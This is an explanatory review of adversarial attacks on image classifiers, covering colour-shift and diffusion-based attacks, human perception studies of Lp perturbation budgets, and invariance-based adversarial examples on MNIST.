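On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced VGG16's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%. The first try alone made the network misclassify more than 14% of images. The L∞-trained model of Mądry and colleagues dropped from 87.3% to 8.4%, so its training gave almost no protection. Training VGG16 on randomly colour-shifted images raised its accuracy under the attack to 69.1%.

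Hosseini and Poovendran offer sample images as evidence about human viewers. They call the change "not visible", meaning that the image looks smooth and natural. The objects in their samples are easy to recognise, but the same colour shift applies to grass, sky and skin, whatever their normal colours. Keeping value fixed also doesn't keep apparent brightness fixed. In CIELAB, a colour space designed to match human perception, lightness runs from 0 to 100. The car's red has a lightness of about 43, and its blue about 28.

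### One bounded colour map

*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) introduces an attack called ReColorAdv. An ordinary Lp attack can change each pixel independently, whereas a functional attack applies a single function to every pixel, so two pixels that had the same colour still match afterwards. Laidlaw and Feizi argue that people notice uniform changes less, which allows larger ones.

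The attack lays a grid of points over the space of all colours and chooses a new colour for each point. A pixel whose colour falls between grid points gets a blend of the new colours at the eight nearest points. No colour may move further than a fixed amount along any axis, and a penalty discourages neighbouring grid points from moving differently, like the smoothness penalty in stAdv.

The smoothness penalty does much to keep the colour changes from being noticed. The grid has 16 × 32 × 32 points with three numbers each, or 49,152 in all, far more than the 3,072 values in a thumbnail. With a finer grid for lightness, the attack sometimes turned the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple.

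Laidlaw and Feizi ran the attack in RGB, where each value could change by about 25 steps out of 255, and in CIELUV, another space in which distance roughly follows perceived difference. The CIELUV version reduced a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 92.2% to 3.0%, and the RGB version reduced it to 5.9%. Converting the images to greyscale first did not help, because the map can also change lightness. Accuracy on greyscale images was 88.3% without an attack and 4.1% with one. A model trained against L∞ attacks kept 50.6% accuracy, compared with 8.4% for another such model under the hue shift. The networks differ, but the limit on how far each colour may move probably explains much of the gap.

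"Functional Adversarial Attacks" describes the images ReColorAdv produces as almost indistinguishable from the originals. Its evidence is a set of example pictures and LPIPS scores, with no ratings from viewers. LPIPS is a distance between the internal activations that a neural network produces for two images, and later attacks use it as the limit on how much an image may change. Adding ReColorAdv to an L∞ attack made the attack much stronger with little increase in LPIPS. The RGB version of ReColorAdv did worse in the examples, where it left bright green patches.

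### Measuring the change as a colour difference

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019), in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, aim for changes that people cannot see. They start with a flat green patch whose RGB values are (15, 240, 15). Adding random noise of up to 15 steps to the green values produces a visible grain. Adding the same noise to the blue values makes no visible difference on a screen, even though every Lp distance from the original patch is the same in both cases.

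To capture this difference, they use CIEDE2000, a formula from the International Commission on Illumination for how different two colours look. It splits the difference into lightness (L), chroma or colourfulness (C), and hue (H), and combines them as

ΔE = √( (ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R · (ΔC/S_C) · (ΔH/S_H) ).

Without the weights S and the last term, this would be an ordinary straight-line distance. The weights come from large studies of human viewers and adjust for equal steps looking larger in some parts of colour space than in others. The last term corrects for how chroma and hue interact.

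According to *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), people generally cannot see a colour difference below 1, can see one between 1 and 2 if they look closely, and can see one between 2 and 10 at a glance. Above 10, the colours are clearly different. These thresholds are for two colours seen side by side, so they are only a rough guide to noise scattered across a photograph.

The straight-line distance in CIELAB is an older and simpler measure, and it puts the car's red and blue about 130 apart. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) uses it because CIEDE2000 is not an Lp distance in any colour space and takes more computation to optimise. A limit on either measure would rule out repainting the car. Such a limit allows large RGB changes that look small, but a hue shift is usually large both in RGB and to the eye.

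Zhao and colleagues built two attacks that use CIEDE2000. The first, PerC-C&W, modifies Carlini and Wagner's attack, which minimises L2 distance together with a term for fooling the model. It replaces the L2 distance with the total colour difference, which is the square root of the sum of ΔE² over all pixels. The second, PerC-AL, steps towards fooling the model when the current image does not yet fool it, and towards a smaller colour difference when it does. Of the images that fool the model, PerC-AL keeps the one with the smallest total colour difference.

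They tested the attacks on 1,000 photographs of 299×299 pixels, with a wrong label chosen in advance for each. All the attacks in the table succeeded every time. The table's last column shows a typical ΔE per pixel, which is the total colour difference divided by 299, the square root of the number of pixels.

| Attack | L2 | L∞ (steps of 255) | Total colour difference | Typical ΔE per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
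| Carlini and Wagner | 0.92 | 8.5 | 114.4 | 0.38 |
| PerC-C&W | 1.22 | 15.6 | 67.8 | 0.23 |
| PerC-AL | 1.13 | 17.0 | 57.1 | 0.19 |

PerC-AL halved the colour difference while doubling the largest change to any value, so a smaller Lp distance did not mean a smaller colour difference. But the typical ΔE is well below 1 in every row, so the ordinary attack may already have been hard to see. Zhao and colleagues say that their method may matter little when the changes are small. It matters more when the attacker wants the model to be confidently wrong. In their most demanding test, the typical ΔE was 0.81 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 0.39 for PerC-AL.

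An image can have a low average colour difference and still contain a few obvious spots. Neither attack performs well in smooth, dull-coloured areas such as a grey wall, so a further version moves the changes into textured parts of the picture. The evidence that people would not notice the changes is the colour difference and some example images. The colour-difference formula is based on studies of human viewers, but nobody tested these images on viewers. *Adversarial Color Enhancement*, a later paper by the same three researchers, questions the field's exclusive focus on imperceptible changes and instead uses a colour filter like those in photo-editing software.

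### Recolouring by region

A wall can be almost any colour, but a face cannot. Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2020), in *ColorFool*, point out that even a small shift in hue can produce plainly unnatural colours, and they limit the change according to what each part of the picture shows. Their program first divides the photograph into regions using a separate network that labels objects. It then treats the regions as follows:

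- People keep their original colours.
- Vegetation stays between green and yellow.
- Water and sky stay between green and blue.
- Everything else may take any colour.

Lightness stays fixed. The attack picks random colours within these ranges, starting with small changes and scaling them up until the model makes a mistake. It changed ResNet-50's label for 91.7% of ImageNet images and 97.5% of CIFAR-10 images. Images made to fool one model often fooled another. Of the ImageNet images made against ResNet-50, 59.2% also fooled the older network AlexNet, although only 11.4% of those made against AlexNet fooled ResNet-50.

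Shamsabadi and colleagues call a change unnoticeable if the objects keep their shape and arrangement and the colours look natural. Under that definition, repainting a red wall purple is unnoticeable. Their evidence is a score from NIMA, a network that predicts how highly people would rate a picture's quality. Images altered by their method, ColorFool, scored 5.24 and the originals 5.23. But NIMA scores each picture without comparing it to the original, so an attractive picture can score well even if it is obviously altered. The score also evidently fails to detect unrealistic colours, which ColorFool's regional limits are meant to prevent, because a version without those limits also scored 5.24 even though they describe its colours as unrealistic.

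cAdv, from Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, leaves the choice of plausible colours to a neural network that colours black-and-white photographs. This network takes a greyscale image and a few hints, which are points where the user supplies the right colour. The attack removes the colour from a photograph and then searches for hints that make the recoloured version fool the classifier. To keep roads grey, it groups the picture into eight clusters by colour and checks how certain the network is about each. It takes its 50 starting hints from the original colours of the clusters with the least doubt, usually the four most certain.

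The attack made ResNet-50 give a chosen wrong label more than 99% of the time. When Bhattad and colleagues used Hosseini and Poovendran's hue shift to target chosen labels on ImageNet, it succeeded 1.2% of the time. When they let their own attack alter the colouring network itself, with no hints, the colours became unrealistic but revealing. In one image, the road turned blue and the classifier labelled the car on it a tench, a kind of fish.

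Bhattad and colleagues tested cAdv on human viewers, which was not done for the colour attacks above. They used the same test as the stAdv study, in which workers pick the more realistic of two pictures, with three seconds per pair. The workers chose the altered version 47.3% of the time with hints from four clusters and 42.7% with hints from one. For Carlini and Wagner's pixel attack, the figure was 49.7%. With at least 6,000 judgements per attack, the gap between 42.7% and the 50% expected from guessing is very unlikely to be due to chance.

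The results support the claim that cAdv images look fairly realistic, but as in the stAdv study, they don't measure whether the workers could see a difference between the two pictures. Keeping more of the original colours made cAdv images more convincing, but fewer of them still fooled the classifier after JPEG compression. A companion attack, tAdv, adds texture from a picture of the wrong class instead of changing colours. It succeeded at least 98% of the time on ResNet-50, and workers chose its images 41% to 43% of the time.

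Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, take plausible colours from real photographs. They built a library of 20 colour distributions for each of 150 kinds of object, such as cars or mountains. For a new image, the attack identifies the objects, draws a distribution for each, and blends them in proportion to the area that each object covers. This gives a target palette with average colour μ_target. Every pixel's colour c then becomes

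c′ = T(c − μ) + μ_target,

where μ is the image's original average colour and T is a 3×3 matrix that stretches and rotates the spread of colours to match the target. The attack tries 50 palettes on a model that the attacker has, keeps the most damaging, adjusts the entries of T by up to 0.2, and repeats the whole process ten times. The objects influence the choice of palette, but a single map then recolours the whole image, as in ReColorAdv. Nothing in the formula protects a face.

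Natural Color Fool fooled the model it had access to, ResNet-18, on 92.9% of images. Its main strength is against models the attacker has not seen. The same images fooled VGG-19 72.1% of the time, compared with 40.8% for cAdv, 39.9% for ReColorAdv and 27.8% for ColorFool. The VGG-19 figures include the 11.4% of images that the model gets wrong without any attack. Yuan and colleagues call the changes "human-imperceptible", but their formal condition requires only that the image be natural. Their evidence is again NIMA's technical score, which fell from 5.03 for the originals to 4.94 for the altered images.

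### Editing an image inside a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. The model is trained on real photographs, so its output tends to look like a real photograph. An attacker can use it to change a picture's content as well as its colours.

The clearest account of how such a model can replace pixel distance comes from Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, whose attack is known as AdvPP. They treat an adversarial example x′ as a random draw from a product of two probabilities:

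p(x′) ∝ p_victim(x′) · p_distance(x′).

The first factor is high when the classifier gives the wrong label the attacker wants, and the second, p_distance, is high when x′ resembles the original x. Penalising squared L2 distance is equivalent to making p_distance proportional to exp(−c‖x′ − x‖²), a bell curve centred on x. On this view, the usual penalty is one model of resemblance, and a better model can replace it.

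AdvPP uses a diffusion model fine-tuned on the single image x, so that it generates variations of that image. An attack then runs as follows:

1. Start from noise and let the fine-tuned model begin removing it.
2. At each step, estimate what the finished picture will look like, and compute which small change would move the classifier towards the wrong label.
3. Nudge the picture in that direction, then continue with the next step.

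AdvPP penalises a change only lightly if the fine-tuned model gives the altered image a high probability, however many pixels differ. For handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues instead trained a model on stretched, rotated and distorted copies of the original, so the constraint depends on which changes the attacker thinks preserve a digit. They report that AdvPP gets past defences more often than earlier attacks, and that people find its changes hard to detect.

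Two other attacks, DiffAttack and ACA, also use a diffusion model to keep their results realistic. ACA edits a latent, a compressed description of the image, and then decodes it back into pixels. Fazlija and colleagues explain that a small change to a latent can alter the content of the picture. ACA applies its Lp budget to the latent, so the decoded pixels may change by any amount. Keeping the latent change small keeps the result similar to a real image but does not ensure that it looks like the original. The evidence for both attacks consisted of automated image-quality scores. Fazlija and colleagues later showed people images from DiffAttack, ACA, AdvPP, the hue shift, cAdv and Natural Color Fool, and the raters noticed the changes in all six.

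## Can a change be small in Lp distance and still alter what people see?

A change can be small in L0 distance, which counts the pixels changed, and still alter which digit people see. Sharif and colleagues edited 75 MNIST digits by hand, changing an average of 35 of the 784 pixels in each, and people gave the edited digits their original labels only 3% of the time. A standard attack changed slightly more pixels, about 38 per digit, but people still read 97% of the attacked digits correctly.

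The edited digits come from one of three user studies, with 399 participants in all, that test whether a small Lp distance is sufficient for two images to look the same. Sharif and colleagues asked separate groups of people to label different versions of the same pictures, choosing from ten options. They didn't ask how similar two images were, because images can be similar in many ways. If one group sees a 3 and another sees an 8, the two versions can't look the same. But two versions that get the same label may still look different.

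In each study, one group saw the originals, another saw images altered by ordinary attacks, and a third saw images at a similar distance from the originals that were meant to mislead people as well as the classifier. Each person labelled 25 images, shown at three sizes because the originals are small, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. All the attacks targeted the two L∞-trained classifiers of Mądry and colleagues.

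| | MNIST, 4–5% of pixels changed | CIFAR-10, L2 = 6 | CIFAR-10, L∞ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 201 | 99 | 99 |
| Accuracy on originals | 95% | 93% | 91% |
| Accuracy on ordinary attacks | 97% | 89% | 79% |
| Accuracy on misleading images | 3% | 57% | 36% |
| Confidence in originals | 4.47 | 4.31 | 4.45 |
| Confidence in misleading images | 4.19 | 2.97 | 3.04 |

For the digits, a team member tried to change as few pixels as possible in a photo editor while watching the classifier's answer. For the thumbnails, an algorithm made the misleading images using the similarity score SSIM. In the L2 study, the attack started from an image with a low SSIM to the original and an L2 distance of exactly 6 from it. It then took gradient steps towards fooling the classifier, rescaling the change to length 6 after each step. In the L∞ study, the program ran PGD and lowered the SSIM a little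 after every step.

The "ordinary" attacks on thumbnails used the same methods but aimed for a high SSIM, so they were probably harder to see than a standard attack of the same size. Even so, people's accuracy fell from 91% to 79% at L∞ = 0.1, a statistically significant drop.

The confidence ratings suggest that the misleading digits and thumbnails failed in different ways. People were nearly as sure about the edited digits as about the originals, so they evidently saw a clear picture of another digit. They were much less sure about the misleading thumbnails, which suggests that many had become hard to recognise. A classifier that keeps the old label for an edited digit is wrong by human standards, and some attacks exploit that failure, but an unrecognisable thumbnail may have no right label.

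### How do these distances compare with the usual budgets?

The thumbnail studies used much larger distances than today's benchmarks allow. An L∞ distance of 0.1 is 25.5 steps out of 255, about three times the common CIFAR-10 budget of 8. An L2 distance of 6 is twelve times the common budget of 0.5. It is also more than the largest L2 distance possible in the L∞ study, which is about 5.5 and comes from shifting all 3,072 values by 0.1.

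Sharif and colleagues took the L∞ distance from an experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues and chose the L2 distance themselves. They acknowledge that it may be impossible to fool people at lower thresholds, but add that lower thresholds may also prevent attacks from fooling classifiers. The second point matters most for robust classifiers like the two they attacked, because ordinary classifiers fail at far smaller distances, as they did in the colour-distance experiments of Zhao and colleagues.

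The L0 result is harder to dismiss because the hand edits changed 4.5% of the pixels, while the standard attack changed 4.9% on average and was allowed to change up to 15%. An L0 limit high enough for this attack to fool the classifier is therefore also high enough for someone to redraw a typical digit.

All three studies show that the Lp ball contains misleading images, but an attack algorithm may never produce one. Sharif and colleagues say their results don't mean that earlier adversarial examples are perceptible. Testing whether benchmark attacks alter what people see therefore requires a separate study of the images those attacks produce.

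### Attacked thumbnails at the benchmark budget

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, ran such a test at the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. They trained a classifier that reached a then-record 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. It got 2,629 of the 10,000 test images wrong. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of those images at their own pace, marking each answer as high or low confidence, and then labelled the clean versions. GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, also labelled the attacked versions.

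The three people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly. Their accuracy was on average 25% lower than on the clean versions, and each person's fell by at least 21%. GPT-4 labelled 44% of the attacked images correctly. If the three people also labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, as the classifier did, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%.

Bartoldson and colleagues call an attacked image invalid if people can no longer recognise the labelled object in it. A correct answer can be a lucky guess, so they counted an image as valid only if at least two of the four judges got it right, or one did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, more than a quarter of the classifier's apparent errors. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the judges gave the same wrong answer as the classifier. The others showed no clear object. Removing the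 invalid images from the benchmark raised the classifier's score to 79.49%.

The estimate of 90.46% probably overstates the harm done by the attack. The drop in accuracy implies that the judges also mislabelled roughly one in eight of the clean versions, so perhaps a third of the shortfall from 100% would exist without any attack. Many of these images were probably hard to classify even before the attack, because the classifier gets about 630 unaltered test images wrong. There were also few judges, all from the research team, and they always saw the attacked images first, which may have helped them label the clean ones. But these problems probably don't explain the whole drop. At 8/255, attacks on a strong classifier seem to make some thumbnails unrecognisable and turn others into pictures of something else.

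*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) gives two more examples at this budget. It corrects an earlier attack on Fort's own defence. That attack started each round of changes from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the change could grow to 160/255 over 20 rounds. Fort reran the attack with the limit of 8/255 enforced and showed two of the successful results to a lecture audience, with a short list of possible labels. Most of the audience mistook an attacked image of a house for a road and one of the sea for a mountain, as the classifier had. The examples show that such images exist, but not how common they are, because there are only two and the defence's inventor picked them by hand.

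### Steering what people see in larger photographs

Thumbnails contain little detail, which is perhaps why faint changes can alter what people see in them. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used photographs of 224×224 pixels (150,528 values) showing animals from nine categories, such as dogs, frogs and crabs. They used PGD to alter the photographs to fool one of four versions of the network ResNet50: an ordinary one, and three adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The 119 online participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of the nine categories.

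Changes of L2 length 30 generated with the network trained at a budget of 3 made people abandon the original category about 90% of the time. When PGD targeted a particular wrong category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Changes of the same length designed to fool the ordinary network had almost no effect. Random noise of this length also does little harm, and it begins to impair recognition only at about 30, according to the supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, the conference version of the study.

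These comparisons, like Wang and Bovik's with portraits of Einstein, hold the L2 distance fixed and vary only the direction of the change. Here, though, the direction determines whether people see a dog or a crab. The time limit doesn't seem to explain the result, because the effect was much the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

A change of length 30 is small compared with the distance between two unrelated photographs, which is typically about 130, but it is large for attack research. Budgets there are typically 3 or less, according to Gaziv and colleagues' project page. A change of length 30 spread evenly over the image would shift every pixel value by about 20 out of 255. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 distance of at most 12.2, so the changes that produced the 90% and 60% results exceed that budget.

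However, the steering began at much shorter lengths. People chose the intended wrong category one time in ten when the change had a length of about 9. Such a change could fit inside the 8/255 ball, but not inside the usual ImageNet ball of 4/255, where the largest possible L2 distance is 6.1. Gaziv and colleagues also made images under an L∞ limit and thought they looked similar to the others, but networks trained against L∞ attacks were much less effective at steering people. It remains unclear how far an attacker could steer people without changing any value by more than 8 steps.

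A follow-up, *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), applied the approach to the activity of neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys rather than to people's answers.

Robust networks are still imperfect guides to human vision. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four ImageNet classifiers, all trained against L∞ attacks at 4/255. They generated 1,008 images, each of which made two of the classifiers confidently disagree, and asked 60 people which of the two answers was right. On images designed to make a given classifier disagree with another, its answer matched a person's choice 49% to 51% of the time, no better than chance. The majority choice of the other participants matched that person's choice 85% to 87% of the time.

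These images came from an image generator with no distance limit, so they aren't evidence of what any Lp ball contains. But they affect how to interpret the steering experiments. If robust networks place category boundaries differently from people, a search guided by one can miss changes that would alter human judgement. Gaziv and colleagues therefore treat their figures as lower bounds. For the same reason, a change that fools a robust network may not mislead a person, so researchers have to test it on people.

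### Brief glimpses

Changes designed using ordinary networks can also affect people, though less strongly. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) attacked ten networks at once, because images that fool many networks tend to fool others too. They gave each network a first layer that blurs the image towards its edges, as the human eye does. Each change had an L∞ size of 32/255, which is four times the CIFAR-10 budget and large enough for people to notice.

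The 38 participants saw each image for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast patterns that cut short further processing. They then chose between two categories, such as cat and dog. Any added noise might cause mistakes under these conditions, so Elsayed and colleagues also tested each image with its change turned upside down. The flipped change has the same size and texture but no longer lines up with the picture.

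Most participants made more mistakes with the attack than with its flipped version: 22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage. In a further test, participants had to choose between two wrong answers. They might have to choose between cat and dog, for example, for a picture of an aeroplane with a change of 40/255 that pushed the networks towards "dog". Participants chose the attack's target category more often than chance, so the changes did more than make the pictures harder to recognise.

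According to Elsayed and colleagues, the images generally keep their original category for people with no time limit. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives error rates for both brief and unlimited viewing. In what appears to be the same brief-viewing experiment, the attack raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped version. With unlimited time, 50 other people sorting cats from dogs made errors on 13.5% of attacked images and 8.9% of flipped ones. Some of the remaining difference may arise because the attack covers up the parts that distinguish a cat from a dog.

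### A slight bias at very small budgets

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested smaller changes, of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps out of 255, on photographs of 256×256 pixels. Changes this small rarely make people mislabel a picture, so counting errors would reveal little. Participants instead saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a given category. In the most informative version, both copies were altered towards wrong categories. For example, one copy of an omelette photograph might be altered to make networks favour "cat", and the other to make them favour a different wrong category.

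If the changes had no effect on people, they would choose each copy half the time. With changes of 2 steps, people chose the copy that the networks favoured 52% of the time, while a network that was not used to make the images chose that copy 85% of the time. The human bias grew with the size of the change and averaged 5 to 7 percentage points over the four sizes. With about 390 participants, this bias is very unlikely to be due to chance.

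The same pair appeared with both questions, "which is more like A?" and "which is more like B?", and the answers changed with the question. Participants therefore cannot simply have been picking the sharper or less distorted copy either.

Strictly speaking, then, even a change of 2 steps is distinguishable, because people who could see no difference would choose at random. The two copies could differ from each other by up to 4 steps, though, since each lay up to 2 steps from the original. An effect of two percentage points is also far from a change in what people see. When participants had to name the object in a single image, they made relatively few errors even at 16 steps. These attacks targeted a group of ordinary networks, and the results of Gaziv and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust networks might have produced more harmful changes of the same size.

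### When do people notice?

An image can keep its label and still look tampered with. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested this with 330 people and bird photographs of 224×224 pixels. Participants first saw examples of clean and attacked images. They then judged 50 images one at a time. These were ten photographs in five versions each, one clean and four with L∞ changes of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

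People almost always missed the faintest changes. At 4 steps, the ImageNet benchmark budget, they recognised most attacked images as altered, and at 8 steps, more than 80%. They weren't just answering "altered" out of habit, because they would then have said the same about the faintest changes.

The participants knew that some images were altered, had seen what an attack looks like, and saw each photograph five times. Someone who sees a single attacked image without warning would probably notice less. Still, the experiment makes it hard to call 8/255 imperceptible on photographs of this size, and it is doubtful that 4/255 is imperceptible either.

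### Which budgets are too large?

These experiments used different norms and image sizes, which makes their budgets hard to compare, so the table converts each budget to steps out of 255 per value. For L∞ budgets the figure is the largest change to any value, and for L2 budgets it is the average (root-mean-square) change.

| Experiment | Image size | Steps per value | Viewing time | Effect on people |
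|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif and colleagues, L2 | 32×32 | 28 on average | No limit reported | 57% accuracy on misleading images |
| Sharif and colleagues, L∞ | 32×32 | 25.5 at most | No limit reported | 36% accuracy on misleading images |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 32×32 | 8 at most | Unlimited | About 7% of the test set invalid |
| Gaziv and colleagues | 224×224 | 20 on average | 0.2 seconds | About 90% abandon the original category |
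| Gaziv and colleagues | 224×224 | 6 on average | 0.2 seconds | 10% choose the intended wrong category |
| Elsayed and colleagues | ImageNet photographs | 32 at most | Under 0.1 seconds | More errors than with flipped changes |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | 256×256 | 2 at most | Unlimited | 52% choose the networks' favourite |
| Redgrave and Czajka | 224×224 | 8 at most | No limit reported | Over 80% of attacked images noticed |

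On CIFAR-10 thumbnails, a perturbation within an L∞ budget of 8/255 can change the label people give, even when they have plenty of time. The evidence is one small study and two lecture examples, but both used the benchmark budget. Most attacked thumbnails keep their label. The exceptions matter more as classifiers improve, because a better classifier makes fewer genuine mistakes, so thumbnails whose label has changed make up a larger share of its remaining errors.

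On photographs of about 224×224 pixels, people often notice changes of 4/255, but none of these experiments shows that such changes make them name a different object. Whether changes of 8/255 do is still an open question, because the attacks within this limit targeted ordinary networks, and the strongest attacks on robust networks used much larger changes. No experiment here varied the image size while keeping the attack the same, so the apparent difference between thumbnails and photographs may partly reflect which classifier the attack targeted.

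Brief viewing makes people easier to mislead, but changes within the distance limit can alter what people see even without it. The thumbnail judges worked at their own pace, and the steering effect persisted with 0.8 seconds of viewing. These experiments did not test the common L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10.

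## What does training against an Lp ball do to a classifier?

Adversarial training penalises a model for changing its answer anywhere in the ball, but not for what it does outside. If the ball does not match what people see, changes outside it that people find harmless may still fool the model, and the model may keep its answer inside the ball even when the true label has changed.

A toy problem shows both. An image has only two values, a and b, each between 0 and 1. People call it "dark" if a is below 0.5 and "bright" if a is above 0.5, and they ignore b. But in the training and test data, every dark image is (0.4, 0) and every bright image is (0.6, 1). One classifier uses only a and another uses only b, each with a cut-off at 0.5. Both label all the data correctly.

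With an L∞ budget of 0.2, an attacker can raise a dark image's first value from 0.4 to 0.55. People would call the result bright, and the first classifier labels it bright too, but the benchmark still labels it dark and counts an error. The same happens in reverse to bright images, so the first classifier has a robust accuracy of 0% even though its labels match people's on every image. The second classifier scores 100%, because a change of 0.2 can't move b across the cut-off. Adversarial training would therefore favour the second classifier, even though it wrongly labels (0.55, 0) as dark, which is inside the ball, and (0.4, 0.7) as bright, which is outside it.

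With a budget below 0.1, the ball no longer crosses the true boundary, and both classifiers score 100%. Training then doesn't favor the correct one, so the mistake at (0.4, 0.7) can remain.

### Invariance-based adversarial examples

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term *invariance-based adversarial example* for the mistake inside the ball. These examples exploit a model that is not sensitive enough to changes that matter, while ordinary adversarial examples exploit one that is too sensitive to changes that don't.

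Jacobsen and colleagues built an ImageNet classifier that can run backwards, from its outputs to an image. Its outputs are 1,000 class scores and many other numbers that it does not use to classify. They combined one photograph's class scores with another's unused numbers and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 class probabilities as the first. A gradient-based attack had a similar effect on ResNet-152, a standard network. Neither network was trained against an Lp ball, so such training is not the only cause of excessive invariance.

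Those experiments put no limit on the size of the change. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, added one. Let f be the classifier, and let O(x) be the label people give to x, or "none" if they can't recognise anything in it. For an image x that f classifies correctly, x\* is an invariance-based adversarial example within budget ε if

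f(x\*) = f(x),  O(x\*) ≠ O(x),  O(x\*) ≠ none,  and ‖x\* − x‖ ≤ ε.

Without the budget, the definition would be trivial to satisfy. Given a picture of an 8, any unmodified picture of another digit that the model mistakes for an 8 would count.

### Why no budget avoids both errors

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance *aligned* with human labels if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Lp distance is not aligned, because a photo of a dog on a lawn can easily be closer in pixel values to a photo of a cat on the same lawn than to a photo of a dog on a sofa.

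Let ε\*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives x a different label, and let x₂ be the image that this change produces. If the distance is misaligned at x, some other image x₁ is further away than x₂ but has the same label as x. The choice of budget then has these consequences:

- If ε is smaller than ε\*(x), x₁ lies outside the ball, and the model may get it wrong.
- If ε is larger than ε\*(x), x₂ lies inside the ball, and a model that gives the same answer throughout the ball must get it wrong.

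The argument relies on people having settled labels even for strange images that would never appear in a dataset. A perfectly robust model is certain to make the second error, but the first is only possible, because a model might classify x₁ correctly for some other reason, such as having trained on rotated images.

Tramèr and colleagues also prove that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had one could label a new image correctly by finding the nearest of a few examples, one from each class. The result applies to every distance, including those based on human perception. But alignment is a very demanding standard, and a distance could fail it and still define a useful region around each image in which the label never changes.

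A model can be too robust and still do well on test data. In the toy problem, this happens because the dataset links b to the class. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in MNIST. The number of pixels brighter than one half presumably has little to do with whether a handwritten digit is an 8, but in MNIST it predicts this fairly well, even after L∞ changes of 0.4.

A test for one kind of error can miss the other completely. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) studies a classifier that has to tell apart points on two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3. The space has 500 dimensions, but the classifier uses only 490 of them to measure a point's distance from the centre. Its accuracy on test data is nearly 100%. An attacker can move a point from the inner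 sphere to the outer one by increasing its ten unused coordinates, and the classifier's answer stays the same. Starting from the outer sphere, the attacker can shrink the used coordinates and increase the unused ones, so that the point stays on its sphere but the answer changes. Neither attack works from the other sphere.

### Turning one digit into another

To test real models, Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST, the only dataset on which researchers had trained models to withstand large Lp changes. Their attack ignores the classifier and looks for the smallest change that gives a digit a new label. For L0 distance it works as follows:

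1. Take a test digit, say an 8, and all the training digits with a different label.
2. Rotate these by up to 20°, shift them by up to 6 pixels, and slant and resize them. Keep the version that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. Suppose it is a 3.
3. Mark the pixels where the two differ by more than 0.5, and group them into clusters.
4. Apply every combination of clusters to the 8. A generative network trained on digits scores how realistic each result looks, and the attack keeps the best.

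The last two steps halve the number of changed pixels on average. Successful attacks changed about 26 of the 784 pixels, fewer than the 35 changed in the hand edits by Sharif and colleagues. The simpler L∞ version moves every pixel towards the other digit by up to ε. One of the researchers also redrew 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people who labelled a digit gave it the same new label.

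| Change | Automated attack succeeds | Redrawing by hand succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 55% | Not reported |
| L∞, up to 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞, up to 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The L0 figure may be slightly too high, because Tramèr and colleagues also count 34 digits that kept their label and 18 on which people disagreed, which leaves 48 out of 100. The 0.3 row matters most because Mądry and colleagues used that budget, which is enough to turn roughly a quarter of MNIST digits into a different digit.

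### Robust models keep the old label

The next table gives the share of successfully altered digits for which each model agreed with people about the new label. All the models classified 99% of unaltered digits correctly. Binary-ABS is a defence that turns every pixel black or white before classifying the image.

| Model | L0 | L∞, 0.3 | L∞, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Trained against L∞ changes of 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
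| Trained against L2 changes of 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Designed to resist L0 changes | 38% | 19% | 27% |

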